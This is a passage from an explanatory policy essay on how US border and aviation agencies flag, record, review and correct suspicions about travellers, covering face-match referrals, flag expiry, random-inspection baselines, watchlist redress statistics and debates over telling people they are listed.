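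Green would keep human review, but he proposes that an agency publish its reasons for adopting an algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and wait for public approval before using the algorithm. For a border agency, that would mean testing how its own officers respond to correct and incorrect flags before relying on their review as the safeguard. Secrecy is the obvious obstacle, though an agency could publish officers' error rates without revealing its targeting rules.

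### Taking the choice away

CBP has also tried the opposite approach. Weiss (2022) reported that officers could no longer override Simplified Arrival, the agency's face-matching system at airports, when it found that a traveller did not match her document photograph. They had to notify a supervisor and send her to secondary inspection. The rule applied to travellers over 13, and officers had sent about 23,000 people to secondary inspection under it since 2019. CBP presented the rule as a security measure, and the department's inspector general did not recommend changing it.

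The rule prevents a booth officer from dismissing a true mismatch out of habit after seeing many false ones. It also prevents selective overrides, where an officer clears a mismatched traveller who seems respectable but refers another who does not. It is probably more reliable than training for both purposes.

But it also removes the officer's ability to correct the machine. If the system rejects Marques because she has cut her hair, an officer who can plainly see she is the woman in the photograph must refer her anyway. The agency has made deferring to the computer compulsory, so it is no longer the officer's mistake. If the software wrongly rejects 1% of one group and 3% of another, members of the second group will be wrongly referred three times as often, and nobody at the booth can reduce the difference.

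The secondary officer then makes the judgement, which may be biased. That officer may assume that a colleague doubted Marques, when the colleague had no choice and may not have doubted Marques at all. Or the officer may come to expect false alarms, since most of the people the software rejects are probably genuine. Weiss did not report how many of the 23,000 were impostors.

Moving the decision to a secondary officer can still improve it, because that officer has more time and can look for evidence that doesn't depend on the photograph. Allegheny's screeners did well under those conditions. The European rules would probably allow this design, since the second officer can still reverse the system's result.

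The booth officer's opinion would be useful in secondary inspection, but only after the second officer had compared the faces and recorded a view. The file should also state that the referral was automatic and whether the booth officer saw any mismatch. Otherwise, a later officer who finds the inspection in TECS could assume the booth officer had suspected Marques of using another person's passport.

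## Correcting, expiring and contesting a flag

An officer who questions Ana Marques fairly still has to deal with what earlier officers recorded in her file. If nobody can tell what an old lookout was based on, hiding it until after the first few questions only delays its effect. Agencies can improve the record, and travellers can sometimes challenge it, though in the United States they seldom learn what it contains.

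### Expiry dates and renewed justification

A flag with no expiry date stays until somebody makes the effort to remove it. An expiry date shifts the work to the official who wants the traveller stopped, because the flag lapses unless that official justifies keeping it.

Most information about people also becomes less useful with age. Suppose that half of all couriers give up smuggling each year and new ones replace them, so that one traveller in 1,000 is always a courier. Someone the courier rule flags today has a 1.6% chance of being a courier. Without new information about her, that chance falls to about 0.8% after one year, 0.3% after three and 0.15% after five, which is close to the 0.1% chance for a stranger. An expiry date is a crude way to account for this decline. How long a flag should last depends on the suspicion, since people may stay in a terrorist group much longer than they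 work as smugglers.

CBP's booth instructions and European alerts for discreet checks already lapse unless renewed. But officials who can renew flags with one click will probably renew nearly all of them. A stricter rule would require a reason that would justify a new flag today, and inspections caused by the old flag would not count as one. Short expiry dates would probably have spared some of the Americans in the caravan case repeated inspections.

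The US terrorist watchlist relies on periodic review. The Threat Screening Center is scheduled to review the entries of US persons (citizens, nationals and permanent residents) twice a year. In March 2025, GAO recommended that the centre find a way to monitor whether it keeps to that schedule. It also recommended that the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps the classified information behind many entries, start reviewing its own nominations of US persons every year. Review is weaker than expiry in that an entry stays on the list if nobody reviews it.

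GAO reported in 2024 that CBP also reviews each of its targeting rules during development and regularly afterwards. Reviewers check whether the rule serves its purpose, is supported by current intelligence and avoids unjustifiably burdening legitimate travellers. CBP can retire a bad rule after a review, but this does not by itself remove the records that the rule has already produced.

Expiry will sometimes help a dangerous person who waits long enough. An agency can reduce that risk by letting the flag's instruction to officers lapse but keeping the record. The record then needs to show that the flag lapsed because nobody could justify renewing it. Otherwise, a later officer who finds the record may enter the flag again.

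### Storing the source, the reason and the result

Suppose Marques's file contains her random inspection, a lookout based on her employer's business, and a visa refusal that resulted from the lookout. The next officer could draw very different conclusions from these events, depending on how much the file records about them.

| Short entry | Full entry | What it should do to the odds that she is a courier |
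|---|---|---|
| "Previously referred" | Chosen at random. Officers searched her bags and found nothing. | Lower them |
| "Lookout on file" | Her employer makes a sensor that interests investigators. Nobody suspects her. | Nothing |
| "Visa refused" | The consular officer relied on the lookout above. | Nothing |

An officer who saw only the short entries might count three reasons to suspect her, although the full entries contain none and one of them is evidence in her favour.

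The more likely an inspection was to find something, the more a clean result should lower the odds. The earlier calculation used a likelihood ratio of 0.3 for a clean result, but if the officer only glanced into a bag and would have caught 10% of couriers, the ratio is 0.9 and the result barely lowers the odds. A thorough search for drugs also reveals little about whether a traveller plans to work illegally. "Cleared" is therefore too vague, and a useful entry states what the officer searched, what the officer was looking for and why the traveller was there.

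An agency could make clean inspection results count against a flag automatically. For example, the system could cancel a lookout's instruction after two thorough inspections found nothing, unless whoever wrote it supplied new evidence. This might also clear a smuggler with a good hiding place, so the agency would still need to inspect some cleared travellers at random.

Secrecy makes it harder to record the source, but an officer doesn't always need to know the source. An agency could give each tip a meaningless reference number and attach it to every record that relies on the tip. An officer who found the same number on a lookout, a visa refusal and a police note would know that all three relied on the same tip.

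### Random inspections as a comparison

To find out whether its flags are useful, an agency has to compare the people it flags with people chosen at random. Suppose officers search 10,000 travellers flagged by the courier rule and 10,000 chosen at random, and catch 70% of the couriers in each group. They will find about 110 couriers among the flagged travellers and seven among the random ones, so searches of flagged travellers find couriers about 16 times as often as random searches do.

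The Customs Service, one of CBP's predecessors, ran a programme of this kind called the Compliance Measurement Examination, or COMPEX. It compared the violations inspectors found in targeted inspections with those they found in random samples, according to GAO's *Customs and INS*. The immigration service had a similar programme. COMPEX continued after the merger that created CBP. In 2012 CBP still told travellers on its website that they might be selected for a COMPEX examination, and the Congressional Research Service's *Border Security* (2014) has a section on the programme.

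GAO began reviewing both programmes before the attacks of September 2001 and found that inspectors did not always choose the sample by the rules or search as thoroughly as the rules required. It warned that the resulting statistics might be unreliable.

Both lapses could distort the comparison. If officers relax when they know a traveller was chosen at random, and catch only 35% of couriers in that group, they will find three or four instead of seven. The rule will then appear to be about 32 times as good as chance, even though it hasn't improved. If officers replace the selected traveller with someone who looks more suspicious, and their instincts are better than chance, the random group will yield more finds and the rule will look worse than it is. The comparison is sound only if officers can't choose the sample and don't know which group a traveller belongs to.

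Rare offences also require large samples. Random inspections expected to produce seven finds could easily produce three, making the rule look 37 times as good as chance, or 12, making it look nine times as good. An agency may need years of random inspections to judge one rule, and it may change the rule before then.

CBP also estimates how many major violations in private vehicles its officers miss, so that it can calculate the share they catch, which it calls the land border interception rate. In 2019, GAO criticised the agency for setting a target below the rate it had reported for fiscal years 2015 to 2018, since such a target gives little reason to improve. The rate also leaves out harmless travellers, so an agency could raise it by searching many more people without improving its flags.

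### Override records and the Cleared List

A false match needs a separate remedy because the listing may be correct but concern somebody else. If Marques shared a name and birth date with a suspected terrorist, deleting the suspect's entry would be dangerous, and Marques's own details would contain no error to correct.

CBP's override records and TSA's Cleared List are meant to stop the same mistake from recurring. CBP creates an override after hearing from the Threat Screening Center, while TSA bases its list on reports from the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, the Department of Homeland Security's office for travel complaints.

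The Cleared List depends partly on travellers entering a seven-digit redress control number, which the complaints office can send them, whenever they book a flight. According to GAO, people on the list who use the number correctly should avoid the delays that a mistaken match causes. A traveller who forgets the number, or whose travel agent mistypes it, may lose that protection for that trip.

The two tools have different triggers, so a traveller cleared by one agency isn't necessarily cleared by the other. Neither tool helps someone who is actually on the watchlist, even if an official listed them by mistake. Rahinah Ibrahim, the doctoral student in the case of the wrongly completed form, was correctly matched to a listing that should not have existed, so neither tool would have applied to her.

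An override also leaves the many other grounds for extra screening in place, including random selection and the booth officer's discretion. It does not remove what officers wrote while they believed the false match. If one of them described Marques as evasive when questioned about a stranger's contacts, that remark could still influence an officer who never saw the match.

### Sending corrections to every copy

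Corrections to a source record reach CBP's targeting system quickly, but a visa refusal based on the old information stands. To correct the refusal too, an agency would have to log everyone who received the flag, send them the correction, and ask them to confirm that they had acted on it. The recipients would then have to reconsider any decision they had based on the flag. The judge in Ibrahim's case ordered something close to this for one person, after a trial. Agencies could do it routinely if they kept a log from the start.

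Corrections need to go back to the source too. Suppose a lorry driver appeals after TSA refuses him a transport credential, and proves that an allegation against him is false. The agency that made the allegation may not know about the appeal. GAO recommended that the Threat Screening Center develop procedures for sending such updates to the agencies that nominated the person or supplied the information. The centre would also need a procedure for reviewing the person's status when those agencies sent it updates.

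GAO's other recommendations suggest that even simple corrections could take a long time. It asked the National Counterterrorism Center to set time frames for removing or changing US persons' records in its classified database and monitor whether it met them. It also asked the Threat Screening Center to reword its requests to that center about complaints so that they called for an answer, or at least a progress report, by the due date.

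Sending a correction widely may alert some recipients to a suspicion they had never noticed. Agencies could limit this by notifying only those whose staff had opened the record or received it directly. For automatic copies, deleting them without notice would be enough.

### What complaints achieve

Redress is a procedure for asking an agency to correct or remove a record. According to GAO, US persons sent the redress programme about 20,000 inquiries between 7 December 2021 and 30 September 2023. Of these, 289 (1.5%) came from people who were on the terrorist watchlist or whom officials had mistaken for someone on it. Most of the other inquiries were unrelated to the watchlist, and some came from people who had been selected at random.

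| Outcome of the 289 complaints | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the person's status | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
| Mistaken for a listed person | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less restrictive part of the watchlist | 9 | 3% |

Of the 268 complainants who were on the watchlist, 88 (33%) were removed. The error rate for the whole list is probably different, because people who complain are unlikely to be typical of those listed. They have noticed a problem, think they can fix it and may have better grounds than people who stay silent. If we generously assume that 7,000 US persons were listed, the 88 removals amount to about 1.3% of them. That would be the error rate only if everyone who did not complain belonged on the list, which is implausible.

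A removal doesn't always mean that the original listing was a mistake. Officials told GAO that a person could be correctly listed and later cut ties with a suspect or supply new information. A "no change" result doesn't show that a listing was right either, because the government was reviewing its own decision and the person usually could not see the evidence. The 21 mistaken matches were errors in matching people to the list, so they don't show how accurate the list itself is. All these figures leave out foreigners, who make up more than 99% of the records.

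People also have little idea whether they are listed. Of 370 people who complained in 2022 of being on the watchlist, only nine were on it. GAO's figures imply roughly 150 listed complainants a year, so the two counts must cover different groups of complaints. This may partly be because listed people often complain about something else. GAO found that people's reasons for complaining included extra screening before boarding, secondary inspection and a refused application for Global Entry. The small number who were right about being listed therefore doesn't show that the list rarely causes trouble.

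After the ordinary complaint, a US person refused boarding because of the No Fly List can ask for confirmation of the listing and, where possible, the reasons. The person can then submit evidence and appeal to the head of TSA. In the period GAO studied, nine people asked for more information. By the end, one had moved to a less restrictive list and eight were still waiting. One person appealed and stayed on the No Fly List.

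Officials told GAO that filing an information request or contacting a member of Congress or an ombudsman generally does not change or reveal a person's watchlist status. A lawsuit can speed up a review. When someone sues after filing a watchlist-related complaint, the Threat Screening Center has an informal policy of asking the relevant agencies for any updates within ten days. For ordinary complaints, GAO recommended that the agencies agree on overall time frames, including for No Fly cases. The Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office reported an average response time of 11 days, but it responds only about nominations from within the department.

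### Whether to tell people that they are listed

The US government generally neither confirms nor denies that someone is on the watchlist. It makes an exception for US persons on the No Fly List, because a court found that the earlier complaints procedure violated their right to due process. The dispute is now about people who can fly but get extra screening almost every time.

In January 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, published a multiyear review of the watchlist (PCLOB, *Events and Press*). The majority wanted to give more information to Americans on the Selectee List whom officers repeatedly screen. Beth Williams, the board's Republican member, dissented, arguing that disclosure would help terrorists evade detection.

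One argument for telling people why they were flagged is that they can then explain the trip, charity or cousin that worried officials. Otherwise they can only insist that they are harmless, which a guilty person would also do. Secrecy also delays the government in discovering its own mistakes, as it did in Ibrahim's case.

Staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee found that complainants do not learn why officers keep screening them or whether a complaint will affect their watchlist status. Complainants therefore can't tell whether the complaint worked until they next travel, and even then a random check could make a successful complaint look like a failure. Oddly, people the government considers dangerous enough to ban from flying can learn their status, while people it considers less dangerous cannot.

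One argument against telling people they are on the Selectee List is that secrecy is more useful there than for the No Fly List, since someone on the No Fly List finds out at the airport that he can't board. A terrorist who learned he was on the Selectee List could give his task to an accomplice, stop contacting other suspects or destroy evidence. Disclosure could also expose the government's sources, since even a short summary might let a suspect work out who had informed on him.

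A general right to ask whether one is listed would be even riskier, since every member of a group could apply and the group would then send someone who was not listed. Officials therefore have to refuse to answer harmless people too, because refusing only suspects would reveal their status. Defenders of secrecy can add that the harm is smaller here, because extra screening delays and demeans a traveller but does not stop him from reaching his destination.

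The majority's proposal avoids some of these objections because it covered only people who face repeated screening, who can often guess that they have been flagged. If TSA chose 5% of passengers at random, an ordinary passenger would have a one in 64 million chance of being chosen on six flights in a row, so a terrorist stopped six times would know that the screening was not random. He would still learn more from official confirmation, since repeated screening can have other causes, and more again from an explanation. The security argument is therefore stronger against giving reasons than against confirming what a traveller has already guessed. But confirmation without reasons would also be the least help to an innocent person trying to clear his name.

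An unclassified summary of the government's reasons may do little to help someone contest a No Fly listing, as a recent case shows. Saad bin Khalid, an American of Pakistani descent, says he first received enhanced screening in 2012, at 16 or 17, when he flew from Pakistan to the United States. FBI agents questioned him after the flight. In 2019 an airline refused to let him board, and he filed a complaint. According to Reason's *D.C. Circuit Opinion About the No Fly List* (2026), he then received a summary that cited concerns about his association with a known terrorist organisation and about his candour in the 2012 interview.

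Khalid replied through a lawyer that he had been a minor and had told the truth as well as he could remember. TSA kept him on the list, and in April 2026 a federal appeals court dismissed one of his challenges and rejected the others. The summary gave him a chance to respond, but he could hardly disprove an impression agents had formed of him years earlier.

His case also raises the problem of flags carrying over between encounters. By his account, the enhanced screening came before the interview, and the agents' doubts about his answers later became one of the stated grounds for barring him from flying. If the agents knew of an earlier flag, it could have affected how they interpreted his answers. They may equally have had good reasons for their doubts, since TSA also relied on a recommendation that is not public.

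An independent reviewer with security clearance could test such an impression without revealing the sources to the traveller. The reviewer could ask what Khalid had said, what the agents already believed about him, and whether any other evidence supported their doubts. This would answer much of Williams's objection, though the traveller would have to trust someone who could not tell him what was in the file.

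### What became of the recommendations

The White House had told three members of the privacy board to resign by 23 January 2025, the day the watchlist report came out, or face dismissal. It did not ask Williams to leave. According to The Record, the board needs at least three members to finalise policy recommendations or start new inquiries. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reported that Williams was still the only member in April 2026, and that there were doubts about whether such a board could be independent. President Trump had dismissed two members without cause, and their case was still before the courts in November, according to James (2026) in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

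As of late November 2026, the board's news page listed later work, including talks on transatlantic data transfers, but no follow-up to the watchlist recommendations. Agencies may have adopted some of them without announcing it. The board's only remaining member opposed giving greater notice.

GAO's 24 recommendations of March 2025 were better received, as all seven agencies that commented agreed with those addressed to them. By August 2025 GAO had closed one as implemented, because the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office had begun monitoring how quickly it answered complaints about watchlist entries. The other 23 were still open. The department expected to finish a process for updating its survey of complainants by June 2026, and one for analysing the answers by June 2027. GAO's page for the report showed no newer count a year after publication.

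The published recommendations deal mainly with reviews, deadlines and coordination, and four others are secret. The published ones could get a wrong entry off the list sooner, but none would let a person on the Selectee List find out why officers keep stopping her.

In 2023, the Senate committee's staff had proposed more, asking Congress to require a plan for reforming redress and annual figures on every extra screening by TSA and CBP. The figures would include the reasons for the screenings and any sign that particular people or communities were being stopped disproportionately. The Department of Homeland Security told CBS News that it shared the concern for civil rights but that some findings lacked "important context" (*Overly broad terrorist watchlist poses national security risks, Senate report says*).

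Two House bills cover parts of this agenda. One, introduced in August 2025, would require the department to check the quality of nominations before submitting them and to audit its nominations of US persons every year, according to BillTrack50 (2025). It was referred to a subcommittee three days later, the last action recorded in Congress Docket's *Terrorist Watchlist Data Accuracy and Transparency Act* (2025). The other, introduced in December 2025, would require the FBI to report annually to Congress on how many US persons are on the watchlist. The first reports would have been due in January 2026, but congress.wiki's *Terrorist Watchlist Modification Review Act* (2025) records no progress since the bill was introduced.
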